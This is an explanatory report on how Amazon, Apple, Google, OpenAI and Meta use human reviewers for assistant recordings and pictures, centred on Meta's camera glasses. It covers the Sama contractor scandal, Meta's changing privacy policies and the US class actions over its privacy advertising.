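In April 2019, Bloomberg reported that thousands of Amazon employees and contractors were listening to and transcribing recordings from Alexa, the assistant in Amazon's Echo speakers. According to MacRumors' *Thousands of Amazon Employees Listen to Alexa Requests for Improvement Purposes* (2019), the recordings came with the customer's first name, an account number and the device's serial number, but not the customer's full name or address. Amazon said it annotated only "an extremely small sample".

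Amazon customers already had a setting that stopped the company from using their recordings to develop new features. That August, Amazon explained that the setting also kept recordings away from human reviewers. It changed its wording to say that recordings could be "manually reviewed" unless customers turned the feature off, according to a Verge story reproduced by techyes. Amazon still has people review a sample of what customers say to Alexa and lets customers exclude their recordings.

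Apple had told its users less about human review than Meta did. The Guardian reported in 2019 that contractors regularly heard extremely sensitive material from Siri, Apple's assistant. At the time, Apple's privacy policy and security documents did not explicitly mention human oversight, according to MacRumors' *Apple Suspends Program That Lets Employees Listen to Siri Recordings* (2019). Meta's general terms in February 2026 at least mentioned manual review.

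Apple suspended the programme and apologised within the month. According to MacRumors (2019), the company said it would stop keeping audio by default and would let only its own employees listen to recordings, and only if the user had opted in. It also disclosed that it had reviewed less than 0.2% of Siri requests.

The opt-in did not cover computer-generated transcripts of Siri requests, which Apple went on using. People who objected had to turn Siri off, according to MacRumors' *Apple Will Continue to Review Computer-Generated Siri Transcripts Regardless of Opt-In Status* (2019). This is still the case.

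Google faced the same complaint in July 2019, when the Belgian broadcaster VRT reported that contractors were listening to Google Assistant recordings, some made by accident. Google paused the reviews and later limited them to users who had agreed. Similarly, it uses audio recordings from Gemini, its newer assistant, to improve its services only if the user turns that on.

Facebook, as Meta was then called, was paying contractors to transcribe users' audio chats. The contractors did not know how the company had obtained the recordings. Smith (2025), in *Meta contractors say they can see Facebook users sharing private information*, recalls that Facebook said the recordings came only from people who had opted into transcription, and that it had paused the practice. Opting in was weak evidence that these users had agreed to a stranger listening, since they may have assumed that software did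 the transcribing. Still, Facebook could point to a choice they had made, which Meta could not do in 2026 for Americans who used Meta AI on the glasses.

### Apple's settlement over accidental recordings

Some Apple customers sued over recordings Siri made when they activated it by accident. In *Lopez v. Apple, Inc* (2025), the US District Court for the Northern District of California approved a $95 million settlement. It covered people in the United States whose private conversations Apple had obtained, or shared with third parties, through an unintended activation between September 2014 and the end of 2024. The court found the settlement fair but did not rule on whether Apple had broken the law.

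Particle.news' *Apple Sends Siri Settlement Payments as Google Seeks Approval* reports that Apple's settlement paid an average of about $8 per device, and that Google was then asking a court to approve a separate $68 million settlement. Lawyers for Apple's customers had estimated that the company could owe roughly $1.5 billion if it lost at trial, according to Fortune (2025). Apple also agreed to delete Siri recordings from before October 2019, according to OpenClassActions' *Apple Paid $95 Million Over Siri Secretly Recording You*.

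The settlement matters for Meta because it concerned misactivations, which on Meta's glasses can produce a picture as well as a recording.

### Amazon's change in 2025

Some Echo owners could once choose a setting called "Do Not Send Voice Recordings", which made their speaker process commands itself instead of sending the audio to Amazon. SecurityWeek's *Amazon Ends Little-Used Privacy Feature That Let Echo Users Opt Out* reports that Amazon withdrew the option on 28 March 2025. In an email quoted by NDTV, Amazon told affected customers that it would switch them to "Don't save recordings", and that it would process their commands on its servers and then delete the audio.

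Amazon's customers could no longer keep their voice recordings off its servers, but they could still refuse to have them stored. A month later, Meta went further and stopped letting American owners of its glasses refuse storage.

Amazon customers can still choose not to save any recordings. *Alexa, Echo Devices, and Your Privacy* says that even then, Amazon keeps text transcripts for 30 days, partly to improve its services. It does not make clear whether people may read those transcripts. Choosing this setting also disables voice ID, which recognises who is speaking.

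### What contractors saw in Meta AI chats

Six months before the Swedish report, Business Insider published a similar story about typed conversations with Meta AI. It spoke to four contract workers who reviewed these chats. They had found the work through Outlier and Alignerr, two companies that recruit people to help train AI systems. The Hans India's *Meta Contractors Accessed Private AI Chats Containing Personal Data* describes the task as evaluating thousands of real conversations.

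The workers said they repeatedly saw names, phone numbers and email addresses. Two had seen selfies that users sent to the chatbot, according to Entrepreneur's *AI Contractors at Meta Could See Users’ Personal Data, Including Selfies*. Some users had sent explicit photos, often while talking to the chatbot as they would to a friend or partner.

The workers also said that unredacted personal data was more common in Meta's projects than in similar work for other Silicon Valley clients. Few outsiders see how several companies prepare material for reviewers, so this is some of the most direct evidence on how Meta's review compares with other companies'. But the evidence is thin, because the four workers may have had unusually personal projects, and their experience with chats doesn't show how Meta prepared footage from the glasses.

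Meta told Smith that it had strict policies on access to personal data and that "we intentionally limit what personal information they see". It added that contractors on projects to personalise its AI could see certain personal information, as its privacy policies and AI terms allowed. Meta therefore intended contractors on those projects to have some of the access that the workers described. Six months later, it referred the Swedish newspapers to much the same documents.

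### What the companies tell users now

Google is the closest comparison, because its Gemini assistant also runs on camera glasses. Samsung opened pre-orders for Gemini-powered glasses in South Korea and the United States on 12 November 2026 (Shaik, 2026, *Samsung's Intelligent Eyewear glasses go on pre-order today in Korea and US*). The glasses use Google's Android XR software and come in frames by Gentle Monster and Warby Parker (Bonggolto, 2026, *Google and Samsung's smart glasses are here, and they're cheaper than Meta's*).

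Google says in its *Gemini Apps Privacy Notice* (2026), which covers Gemini on Android XR, that human reviewers, including some who work for its service providers, look at some of the data it collects. It asks users not to enter confidential information that they "wouldn’t want a reviewer to see". If users turn off the Keep activity setting, Google doesn't have people review their future chats to improve its services unless the users send feedback. Gemini still answers them, but some connected apps stop working with it. Google still keeps those chats for 72 hours and may have people review them for safety.

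Google may show reviewers the photos that users upload if Keep activity is on. But it does not use video from Gemini Live, its equivalent of Meta's Live AI, to improve its services unless the user turns on a separate setting. The bedside-table clip most likely came from a session that someone forgot to end. By default, Google would not send video from such a session to reviewers to improve its services.

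Someone wearing the new glasses can ask a single question about what they see, but Google does not explain whether the picture used to answer it counts as an upload or as Live video. If it is an upload, a reviewer may see it by default, as with Meta's glasses before September 2026. The wearer could, however, turn off Keep activity and go on asking questions, which owners of Meta's glasses could not do then.

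OpenAI, which makes ChatGPT, says on its consumer data help page that authorised staff and service providers may access content to improve its models, "unless you have opted out". The content it may use includes images and files, and OpenAI asks people not to enter sensitive information they would not want reviewed. Training is on by default. According to OpenAI's *Data controls in ChatGPT*, users can turn it off and keep their chat history, but OpenAI may still train on a whole conversation if they rate an answer in it.

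Apple's *Siri, Dictation & Privacy* begins by stating that Apple stores transcripts of what people say to Siri and may review some of them. Apple does not store the audio unless the user opts in, and its *Improve Siri and Dictation & Privacy* still allows only Apple employees to listen. For Apple Intelligence, its newer set of AI features, Apple sends harder requests to servers designed so that even Apple cannot see the content.

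The table compares these rules with Meta's American rules at the time of the Swedish report.

| Assistant | Where does the company name human review? | Can users refuse it and keep the assistant? | Are images covered? |
|---|---|---|---|
| Meta AI on the glasses, February 2026 | For voice, in the documents about the glasses; for pictures, only in general terms and policies | No | Yes |
| Google's Gemini, including on Android XR | In Gemini's own notice, with a warning | Yes for product improvement, with the loss of some connected apps; no for safety checks | Uploaded photos by default; Live video only if the user agrees |
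| Amazon's Alexa | In the questions and answers about Alexa | Yes for voice recordings; unclear for transcripts | Unclear; Amazon may use attachments to improve its services |
| Apple's Siri | In the first sentence of Siri's notice | Audio review is off unless the user opts in; for transcripts, no | The Siri notices describe review of speech and text only |
| OpenAI's ChatGPT | On the help page about user data, with a warning | Yes for model improvement; no for abuse, support or legal matters | Yes |

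None of the companies describes a warning that appears whenever someone asks a question. Apple comes closest by asking about storing and reviewing audio when people set up a device. The others put the information in notices or help pages, which many users never open. But someone who looks up how Gemini handles data will find reviewers and photos covered in one place, whereas American owners of Meta's glasses had to piece that information together from several documents.

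The comparison is slightly unfair to Meta because Google last revised its notice in October 2026 and may have improved the wording after the scandal. Apple's statement about transcripts, however, dates from 11 February 2026, before the Swedish newspapers published their reports.

Meta also compares well with Google and Apple on some points. It keeps voice recordings for up to a year and stops using them once the user deletes them. Google keeps chats that people have reviewed for up to three years, even if the user deletes them, and Apple may keep reviewed Siri interactions for more than two years. Apple's users must turn off Siri to avoid review of their transcripts, much as American owners of Meta's glasses had to give up the assistant to avoid review.

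Meta is therefore right that human review is common in the industry. Using outside contractors is common too, and Amazon makes almost the same argument when it calls human review "an industry-standard practice". But Meta's claim does not hold for the choice it gave users. Google and OpenAI both let people send pictures to an assistant while keeping those pictures out of review for product improvement, an option Meta did not offer its American users until late September 2026.

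### Does a camera on the face change the comparison?

Chatbot users choose what they type or upload. People who sent explicit photos to Meta AI may not have expected a contractor to look at them, but they had picked the photos themselves. People wearing Meta's glasses have much less control over what they send, so Meta's advice to withhold sensitive information was of little use to them. Google's similar warning will have the same problem now that Gemini runs on glasses.

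Smart speakers are a better comparison. They also start recording by accident and pick up people who never agreed to the terms, and the 2019 reports showed that reviewers heard private moments as a result. But a speaker usually stays in one room, and an Echo has a button that cuts power to its microphones, which guests can press or ask the owner to press. Someone in a changing room or on a train can't switch off a stranger's glasses. A picture can also show a face, a naked body and a bank card at once, while a voice recording usually reveals less about people who aren't speaking.

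Ryan Clarkson, a lawyer for the plaintiffs in the American lawsuit against Meta, told Hong that his firm had heard from many people who had never used the glasses but were "being confronted with being recorded" by others. He has an interest in the case, but his point applies to any company that sells such a product. Google asks Gemini users to get permission before they record people in a Live chat, so bystanders depend on the user to ask them, just as they depend on the wearer of Meta's glasses.

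Comparing Meta's glasses with chatbots and speakers makes its practice look more ordinary than it was. Glasses collect more that the user did not choose to send, and more about other people, so notice should be clearer and refusing should be easier. For pictures, Meta's American users had less clear notice and less ability to refuse than people who typed questions into ChatGPT.

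## What did Meta change after the reports?

Meta ended its contract with Sama within two months of the newspapers' report, and Sama then announced more than a thousand redundancies in Nairobi. Human review continued without Sama. Meta also revised its privacy policies several times in 2026, but in the sections on the glasses it still mentioned reviewers only in connection with voice. Seven months after the report, Meta introduced an opt-out for visual data, the change that helped users most.

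### The end of the Sama contract

On 16 April 2026, Sama said it had received formal notice from Meta to end a "major engagement at its Nairobi office", according to AP's *Former Meta contractor Sama to lay off more than 1,000 workers* (2026). Sama issued a redundancy notice for 1,108 people, most of whom worked on the programme Meta was ending, according to Capital FM's *Sama to lay off 1,108 Nairobi staff after Meta contract exit* (2026). Meta's notice must have arrived some time before 16 April, because Sama had first tried to persuade Meta to keep the work in Nairobi.

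TechCabal's *Sama to lay off over 1,100 Kenyan workers after Meta contract ends* describes the contract as covering annotation for Meta's AI systems in general, with the Ray-Ban glasses as one example. Many of the 1,108 workers who lost their jobs may therefore never have seen footage from the glasses.

Meta had been a Sama client since 2017, when about 1,500 Sama staff labelled data for it, according to Vota's (2026) article *IFC Checked Sama's Fire Exits. Nobody Checked the Client Exit*, published on a website about technology in poorer countries. Vota cites a study that put pay at Sama's Nairobi centre at about $301 a month with benefits, roughly two and a half times Kenya's formal minimum wage. It also found that former employees still earned more than the comparison group. But those employees had left one at a time, and Vota points out that nobody has measured what happens when 1,108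 people with the same skills look for work in one city in the same month.

### Why did Meta end the contract?

Meta said it acted because Sama did not meet its standards. Sama denied that anyone had ever told it of a failure. A workers' organisation alleged that Meta was retaliating because employees had spoken to journalists.

Meta's reason is hard to check without knowing which standards it meant. If it meant protecting the people in the footage, Meta itself was responsible for much of that. Former Meta employees had said that software blurred faces before annotators worked on the footage. A Sama worker called Grace told Tech Policy Press that when staff worked on Meta's AI products, "Everything was on their software, everything was on their apps." Sama controlled the building, the vetting of staff and the support they received, but it probably had little control over which pictures appeared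 on the screen or whether the blurring had worked.

Meta may instead have been referring to confidentiality. More than 30 Sama employees talked to the Swedish newspapers, several of them about users' footage. A client could regard that as a serious breach, even though the workers were raising a matter of public interest. In that case, Meta's explanation and the allegation of retaliation would describe the same decision, and the dispute would be over whether it was justified.

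Sama's denial fits its April statement, when its country lead, Annepeace Alwala, told reporters that "client programs evolve" and mentioned no complaint about quality or security. But a company looking for new clients has an obvious reason not to mention such a complaint. Neither company's public statements include a dated warning from Meta, which would settle the point.

Meta's earlier reliance on Sama also makes its explanation for ending the contract awkward. After the scandal broke, Meta passed on Sama's assurance that it knew of no work involving sexual content or consistently unblurred faces. An American law firm was still reporting this assurance on 9 April, and a week later the contract was over. Meta may have discovered something in the meantime. If not, it had answered questions about its users' privacy by repeating the assurance of a supplier whose standards it would soon find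 unacceptable.

The evidence for retaliation is mainly the timing. Sama, which had worked for Meta for nine years, announced the redundancies 48 days after the newspapers published their reports. HapaKenya (2026), a Kenyan news site, suggests that the decision resulted from legal and regulatory pressure that was already mounting before the reports. Former Facebook moderators have been suing Meta and Sama since 2022 over pay and mental health support, and about 200 of them are seeking $1.6 billion, according to AP.

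WeeTracker's *How Losing One Client Suddenly Collapsed 1000+ Jobs In Kenya's AI Hub* adds that "just weeks before" the redundancies, a Kenyan appeal court ruled that Meta could be sued locally over the moderators' dismissals. That ruling appears to date from September 2024, so it is a poor explanation for a decision in April 2026. WeeTracker also mentions that automation lets technology companies use fewer human labellers, which could explain a gradual reduction in the work better than a sudden end to it.

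The lawsuits don't explain the timing well either, because Meta kept giving Sama annotation work for four years after the first lawsuit. The Swedish report is the most likely trigger because it was new, but Meta's motive is still unclear. Meta could have wanted to punish the workers, protect users from a supplier it no longer trusted, or distance itself from a company that had become an embarrassment.

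An earlier case also shows how much Sama depended on Meta's goodwill. Daniel Motaung led an attempt to unionize Sama's Facebook moderators in 2019, and Sama dismissed him. According to Vota, citing TIME's reporting, Sama wrote in the dismissal letter that his actions had put its relationship with Facebook at great risk. Sama says it fired him for bullying and coercing colleagues. The case isn't evidence of Meta's reasons in 2026, but workers who knew of it had reason to fear that they could lose their jobs for upsetting Meta.

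Annotators elsewhere may well draw the same lesson from the redundancies, whatever Meta intended. This matters to anyone who wants to know how human review works, because almost everything specific the public learned about the footage came from annotators.

### Sama's liquidation

In April, Sama said it would continue annotating data and evaluating AI models. In *Former Meta and OpenAI Contractor Sama Liquidates, Citing Lawsuits*, published by TIME on 9 November, Perrigo (2026) reported that Sama was winding down and selling its assets, according to a letter to its creditors.

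In a letter to creditors, Sama blamed lawsuits for its failure. Losing Meta's work must have made the lawsuits harder to survive, since that work provided the income behind most of 1,108 jobs. Vota writes that Sama had also dropped its work for OpenAI in early 2022 and left content moderation in January 2023, cutting about 200 jobs. The letter is a reasonable source for what Sama says about its debts, but it is not an independent account of why the business failed.

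The liquidation could reduce the moderators' chance of collecting money from Sama if they win, though Meta is also a defendant. It also makes the footage harder to investigate, because there will soon be no company to answer questions about its contracts, training or complaints. Former employees can still describe what they saw. If the work ran on Meta's software, as Grace said, Meta probably holds the most useful records, including which pictures went to which annotators.

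### Did human review continue?

Human review continued after Meta ended the contract. In September 2026, five months after the redundancies, Meta was still telling journalists that it may review what people send to Meta AI. It also introduced an opt-out that month, which would have had little purpose if nobody was still looking at pictures. The FAQ for shop staff, which probably dates from the end of May or later, also describes review by contractors in the present tense.

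Meta has not said who replaced Sama. The Standard's *1,100 face job losses as Meta severs ties with Kenyan content moderator* cites unnamed reports that the replacement is Majorel, an outsourcing firm based in Luxembourg. This evidence is weak because The Standard may have repeated outdated information. The article treats Sama as a moderation company, but AP reports that Sama had already stopped moderating for Meta, and Majorel took over that earlier work in 2023.

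Users therefore have no better way than before to find out which company employs the reviewers or where they work. A new contractor could be more careful than Sama, but its annotators will see much the same things if the same software chooses and blurs the pictures.

### The privacy policies from March to October

Several editions of the Supplemental Policy have new dates that fall after the newspapers' report. The first group, which includes the editions for Singapore, India, Indonesia and Iceland, took effect on 5 March 2026, the week the scandal was spreading worldwide. Meta had probably prepared the text before the scandal rather than in response to it. On the Indian edition, it announced that the updates "come into effect on 5 March 2026", which suggests it had published them in advance.

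Meta revises this policy every few months. One edition took effect on 29 April 2025, and the American edition followed on 21 October. A new date is therefore no evidence that Meta responded to the reports, and only the wording can show whether it did.

The table compares what Meta wrote about the glasses in the American edition in force when the newspapers published and in four later editions.

| Edition | In force from | Voice recordings | Transcripts | Photos and videos sent to Meta AI | What do the "trained reviewers" work on? |
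|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| United States | 21 October 2025 | Stored by default | Stored by default | May be used to improve products | Voice data |
| Singapore | 5 March 2026 | Stored by default | Stored by default | May be used to improve products | Voice data |
| Iceland | 5 March 2026 | Stored only if the user agrees | Used to improve voice services; unclear whether users can refuse | Not listed for improvement | Voice data, if the user agrees to storage |
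| Canada | 29 June 2026 | Stored by default | Stored by default | May be used to improve products | Voice data |
| United Kingdom | 12 October 2026 | Stored only if the user agrees | "Will be used" to improve products | May be used to improve products | Voice data, if the user agrees to storage |

Meta does not say in the glasses section of any of these editions that a person may look at a picture. In the Singapore edition, it still mentions reviewers and outside vendors when discussing voice, but says only that Media "may be used to improve Meta products". This is essentially the American wording from before the scandal.

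The Canadian edition is better evidence of what Meta chose to do, because Meta had four months between the report and 29 June. Meta kept the same two passages. In the section on virtual reality headsets, Meta writes that it analyses people's conversations with Meta AI "using human review and machine processes". The document Meta was rewriting therefore already contained the phrase its critics wanted, but Meta did not extend it to the glasses' camera.

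American owners may have had no new text during these months, since a copy of the American edition saved in May 2026 was still the October 2025 version.

### What changed in the British edition?

The British edition of October 2026 says more about pictures than the Icelandic edition of March. In the British edition, Meta lists Media, transcripts and related data among the information it may use to improve its products, "including AI at Meta". It also includes Media in its list of uses based on its legitimate interests. The corresponding passages in the Icelandic edition don't mention Media, and the clause on improving products doesn't mention transcripts either.

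Some of this difference may be due to region rather than date. The Icelandic text includes an age rule for Spain, so Meta evidently wrote it for the wider European Economic Area. Britain is not part of that area, so British owners could already have had different wording in March. Still, a British wearer who read the policy in October could learn that Meta may use pictures to improve its AI, which the glasses section of the Icelandic text did not mention in March.

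The British wording also makes clear that asking the assistant about something you see can send a picture to Meta. In the passage on photos and videos, Meta says it collects Media when someone interacts with the assistant, "such as when you ask the Meta AI service about what you see". The Icelandic edition includes the same example. In the Canadian and Singapore editions, Meta mentions only interacting with the assistant, so readers must infer that a spoken question can involve the camera.

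Meta's wording on transcripts is more confusing. In the British section on the glasses, Meta writes in one place that transcripts "may be used" for improvement and in another that they "will be used" when people interact with the assistant or submit Media to it. As with headsets, refusing to have voice recordings stored does not stop this use.

Meta mentions reviewers only after this, in the sentence about what happens when storage is on. The British edition therefore has the same problem as the American one, and arguably a worse version of it. Meta now tells readers that it uses pictures to improve its AI and, a few paragraphs later, that trained reviewers work on recordings users have agreed to store. A careful reader would conclude that refusing to store recordings keeps reviewers away altogether, but Meta told journalists in September, without limiting this to Americans, that it may review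 what people send to the assistant.

### More translation on Meta's servers

One change gave Meta more data than before. The glasses can caption or translate a live conversation, which involves processing other people's speech as well as the wearer's. In the March editions for Iceland and Singapore, Meta says this processing happens on the glasses and in the app. In the June edition for Canada and the October edition for Britain, Meta adds that the recordings and transcripts may be processed "on Meta servers".

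In all four editions, Meta promises to delete the audio after the wearer finishes using the feature, but it makes no such promise about the transcripts. Meta doesn't mention reviewers here, and nothing suggests that people have read these translations. But from the March wording, a wearer could have assumed that a translated conversation stayed on the glasses and the phone, which is no longer safe to assume in Canada or Britain.

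### The Meta AI Terms and the general policy

The Meta AI Terms contained Meta's plainest statement that people may review conversations. Meta revised the terms at about the time of the March update, according to *Meta Adjusts Global AI Terms*, a newsletter article from Somantix Ledger, a small site that tracks such documents. The changes it reports don't concern human review.

Meta cut the list of things users may not do from 14 items to eight. The six deleted items matched practices that the EU's AI Act prohibits, such as scraping facial images to build recognition databases and inferring people's religion or sexual orientation from biometric data. Meta also removed a passage that directed people in Britain, Brazil and Europe to their own versions. Somantix Ledger could not tell whether the regional versions kept the six prohibitions.

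These rules applied to users, not Meta, so deleting them did not expose more footage to annotators. Removing the directions made it slightly harder to find out about review, because a European who opened the global terms would no longer learn from that passage that a separate European version existed. Somantix Ledger lists no change to the sentence on manual review and presents its list as the full update, which suggests that the sentence stayed the same.

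Meta updated its general Privacy Policy on 23 July. In a notice at the top, it said it had added details about "agentic AI capabilities", meaning AI that carries out tasks on a person's behalf, and about personalising people's experience of its AI. ConductAtlas' *Change record* (2026) counts 150 modified sentences, six removed and one added, and describes most of the changes as editorial. Neither that summary nor Meta's notice mentions human review, though a computer model wrote the summary and nobody checked it, so it could have missed something.

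### When did Meta start training on questions from the EU?

If the date in the answers for shop staff at Sunglass Hut is right, Meta began training on Europeans' interactions with its assistant on 27 May 2026, three months after the scandal broke. But the year may be a mistake for 2025, when Meta started similar training on the same date.

The staff answers refer to notifications for Facebook and Instagram users, which fits the 2025 programme better than a change specific to the glasses. But the date appears twice with the same year, in a document that otherwise seems to come from 2026.

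The policies somewhat support the later date. In the Icelandic edition of March 2026, Meta did not list pictures from the glasses among the data it used for improvement, and listed transcripts only for improving its voice services. That would make sense if Meta had not yet begun training Meta AI on people's questions in the region. Or Meta may have left this use to its general policy, which already described using interactions with its AI. The British edition of October doesn't settle the matter because it is for a different country.

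Both dates could be correct if Meta began with typed chats in 2025 and added questions from the glasses a year later. But the staff didn't describe two stages in their answers, and a mistake in the year is a simpler explanation. Until Meta confirms the date, the change shouldn't count as one made after the reports.

In either case, the date concerns training, not who looks at the data. Software can learn from some material without anyone labelling it, and people can review pictures for purposes other than training. A European whose questions Meta uses for training would still not know whether an annotator had seen them.

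### New settings and future glasses

Meta's late September 2026 opt-out is the only change known to have given users control over human review of pictures. It addresses the main complaint about refusing review, because wearers can keep pictures from reviewers and still use the assistant.

The opt-out came late, about four weeks after the plaintiffs in the American lawsuit added bystanders to their complaint. Wearers who never open the privacy settings remain subject to review. The opt-out covers only visual data, so it does not restore the switch for voice recordings that American owners lost in April 2025. Bystanders get this protection only if the wearer opts out.

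The British policy took effect soon afterwards. In its section on the glasses, Meta says it may use wearers' pictures but does not mention the switch, the setting that matters most to someone worried about strangers seeing them. Meta refers readers to the Privacy Centre for more about how it uses Media to improve its products. Neither the new policies nor reports of the switch describe a message in the app before a wearer first asks about a picture.

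Meta is also working on prototype glasses that continuously sense the wearer's surroundings, according to a Financial Times report that Fortune relayed in July. Under the reported design, Meta would not store the raw footage and audio, and users would not be able to access them. If Meta keeps that design, annotators could not review footage from a session that someone forgot to end, because the footage would not be stored.

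The same prototypes could be worse for people nearby. Executives had discussed leaving the recording light off while the sensing features ran, though the plans could still change. Meta's spokesperson declined to comment on prototypes but pointed to its Aria research glasses as an example of helping people "without capturing photos and videos the way traditional cameras work". Bystanders would have to trust that this was true, whereas the current glasses have a recording light that the woman in the bedside-table clip could at least have noticed.

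## Did Meta's advertising mislead buyers?

Meta advertised its AI glasses as a product whose owners controlled their own data. This was broadly true of photos in the gallery but not of pictures sent to the assistant, at least in the United States, where until late September 2026 owners could not refuse human review and keep using Meta AI. American buyers are suing over the discrepancy, and their case was still open in October. That month, *Meta Smart Glasses Suit Will Test Privacy Law For Bystanders*, an article by lawyers in Law360, said the case raised unsettled questions about product disclosures.

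### What Meta promised

Meta described the Ray-Ban Meta glasses as "built with privacy at their core" when it opened preorders in September 2023, according to Gioino.

The slogan at the centre of the lawsuits, "designed for privacy, controlled by you", was a headline on Meta's web page about the glasses' privacy. Clarkson Law Firm's *First Amended Class Action Complaint* (2026) reproduces the page as the plaintiffs' lawyers saw it on 4 March 2026, five days after the Swedish report. The lawyers say the slogan was part of a campaign Meta launched after slow sales in 2024, to win over people who distrusted the company.

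The table sets Meta's promises beside what American owners could do when the newspapers published.

| Promise | Where and when it appeared | The position in February 2026 |
|---|---|---|
| "Built with privacy at their core" | Preorder statement, September 2023 | Too vague to compare with any one rule |
| "Designed for privacy, controlled by you" | Meta's privacy page for the glasses, March 2026 | Owners could not refuse human review and keep the assistant |
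| "You're in control of your data and content" | The same page | Owners could delete voice recordings, but not stop Meta from storing new ones while they used Meta AI |
| "Control over what content you choose to share with others, and when" | The same page, about settings | True of gallery photos; for questions, Meta AI decided whether to take a picture |
| Privacy steps "like removing key identifiable information" | The same page, about AI features | Software blurred faces but missed some |
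| "Put you in control of your privacy" | Meta's official store on Amazon, cited in March 2026 | The same as for "controlled by you" |

The promise about identifiable information is the most specific of these, and it supports both sides of the argument. A buyer who read it could tell that Meta does something with pictures from the AI features, since it would otherwise have nothing to remove. But the buyer would probably assume that a computer removes the information, and would not learn that a contractor might look at the pictures afterward.

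The lawyers also rely on remarks by Mark Zuckerberg, Meta's chief executive, which are weaker evidence. In September 2025 he praised a wristband for the glasses because it lets people type messages in private. He meant private from people nearby, which has little to do with reviewers. When an interviewer asked him that month about glasses that see and hear everything, he doubted that they would keep it all and said that "giving people control over that is important". He was giving his view of where the technology should go, and few buyers would take it as a description of the settings on the glasses then on sale.

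Meta kept emphasising privacy after the scandal. On 26 March, the lawyers wrote that it was still promoting the glasses as "Built for your privacy and others' too". In July its spokesperson made the same case to Fortune. By September, according to Hong, Meta's product website was telling customers about the recording light and how to manage or delete their photos, videos and voice interactions. These controls are real, but none of them stops a reviewer from seeing a picture before its owner deletes it.

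### What buyers heard in shops

Many people buy the glasses from an optician or a sunglasses shop and never see Meta's privacy page. When the Swedish reporters visited ten shops in Stockholm and Gothenburg in autumn 2025, many of the staff thought everything stayed in the app on the customer's phone.

The staff's belief that nothing leaves the phone goes further than Meta's slogans. "Controlled by you" allows for data going to Meta if the owner agrees, but a customer who thinks no data leaves the phone has no reason to ask about reviewers. The visits don't show where the staff got the idea. They may have been thinking only of gallery photos.

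The Swedish visits are not evidence of what American customers heard. Mateo Canu, one of the two original American plaintiffs, bought his glasses in a Sunglass Hut shop, but his lawyers base his claim on advertising and marketing, not on anything a salesperson told him. Sunglass Hut now has a sheet for its staff that includes an answer about contractors, but it probably came too late for Canu, since it seems to date from May 2026 or later.

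### The lawsuits of March 2026

Canu, who lives in Los Angeles, and Gina Bartone, of New Jersey, sued on 4 March 2026 in the federal court for the Northern District of California. MediaLaws' *Designed for Privacy* names the defendants as Meta Platforms and Luxottica of America, part of Meta's eyewear partner. The Clarkson Law Firm brought the case as a class action. According to Top Class Actions (2026), the plaintiffs proposed to represent everyone who had bought the glasses in the United States. They accused Meta of breaking state consumer protection laws, and asked for a jury trial, damages and restitution of the money buyers had paid.

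Other lawsuits followed quickly. Truth in Advertising's *Meta AI “Smart” Glasses* lists eight class actions filed in the same court that month, all about the claim that Meta designed the glasses for privacy. Two of them also name Sama as a defendant. By October, Law360 was describing a consolidated suit, in which the court handles related cases together.

On 26 March the Clarkson lawyers expanded their case, which then had 19 plaintiffs and was before Judge Edward Chen. They now divided the people they wanted to represent into purchasers and users. The purchasers say that Meta's advertising misled them and that they paid too much as a result. The users say that Meta recorded and passed on their private moments without their consent. Someone who received the glasses as a gift has no claim of overpaying but could still belong to the group of users.

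For the purchasers, the lawyers claim false advertising, breach of warranty, negligent misrepresentation and unjust enrichment. The warranty claim is that the slogan was a promise about the glasses and that Meta broke it. Besides money, the purchasers want an injunction, a court order that would make the companies change what they do. The complaint includes a statement that Bartone and Canu would like to buy the glasses again if the promises were true, because a court can only order a change in future advertising for someone whom that advertising might still harm.

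A further amended complaint, filed on 31 August, added dozens more consumers and claims on behalf of bystanders, according to Law360's *Meta AI Glasses Privacy Suit Expands To Add Bystander Class*.

Reports in September described more litigation, some of which may be the same enlarged case. MediaPost's *Lawsuits Mount Over Meta's Smart Glasses* (2026) relays a Los Angeles Times story about more than 70 users who allege that the glasses captured intimate footage of them and exposed it to reviewers abroad. Sellers's *New Meta smart glasses class action could test where privacy claims land* (2026) describes a 230-page suit that combines wiretap claims with the argument that the glasses are defective. In October, Law360's *Meta Glasses Record Convos Without Being Asked, Suit Says* reported on a separate proposed class action. In it, a user alleges that his glasses recorded several conversations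 although he had not said the trigger words, which would mean that he had not chosen to share those recordings in any ordinary sense.

### Do the allegations match the evidence?

The plaintiffs' central allegation is that Meta sent users' footage to workers in Kenya who saw intimate scenes. This allegation rests on the Swedish report, and Meta has admitted the general practice. But several of the lawyers' claims go further than the evidence.

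They allege that the glasses send every photo and video to Meta's servers, where Meta stores them and uses them to train its AI. That is wrong for ordinary gallery photos and videos, which stay on the phone by default. MediaLaws makes a similar mistake when it describes sunglasses that silently stream their wearer's most intimate moments to reviewers.

They also allege that Meta knew from the 2021 launch that reviewers would see intimate content. The glasses sold that year could not yet answer questions about pictures, so the allegation is much more plausible for the years after 2024. The statement that Meta "never disclosed" the practice leaves out the Meta AI Terms, which mention manual review.

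Proving that annotators saw a particular person's footage will be harder than proving that they reviewed users' footage at all. The lawyers allege that annotators at Sama received private footage from Bartone's own glasses, but only "on information and belief", which means they think it is true but don't yet have direct proof. Meta's records could settle this if they show which files went to which annotators. Plaintiffs in an American lawsuit can demand such records before trial, once the case gets that far.

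The purchasers don't need to prove that anyone in Nairobi saw their footage for their main claim. If a slogan misled them into paying more, they lost money when they bought the glasses.

### Would a reasonable buyer be misled?

Under California's advertising laws, an advertisement can be misleading even if it is literally true. The test is whether a significant part of the public, acting reasonably, would be likely to misunderstand it. The plaintiffs adopted this language in their August complaint, arguing from what "no reasonable consumer would expect" of a product marketed as protecting privacy, according to MLex's *In US privacy suit over Meta AI smart glasses, amended claims filed* (2026).

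Meta told Hong that it disagreed with the allegations and would fight them, but it did not set out a legal defence. In statements to the press it has relied on its privacy policy, so the case may well depend on whether fine print can correct the impression given by an advertisement's headline. The Ninth Circuit, the federal appeals court whose decisions bind the judge in San Francisco, has ruled on that question in cases about groceries and toiletries.

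In *Williams v. Gerber* (2008), parents sued over a toddlers' snack called Fruit Juice Snacks. The packet showed oranges, peaches, strawberries and cherries, but the only juice inside was white grape, from concentrate. Although the ingredients list was accurate, the court allowed the case to go ahead because shoppers should not have to read the small print on the side of a packet to discover that the front is misleading. They may expect the list to confirm the claims on the front. The court added that a judge can rarely decide such a question without hearing evidence.

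In *McGinity v. Procter & Gamble* (2023), by contrast, the court ruled against the customer. He had bought Pantene shampoo labelled "Nature Fusion", with a picture of an avocado, and argued that the label suggested a natural product. The court found the phrase ambiguous, since "fusion" could equally mean a mix of natural and synthetic ingredients. It reasoned that a reasonable shopper who cared would check the back label, which resolved the ambiguity.

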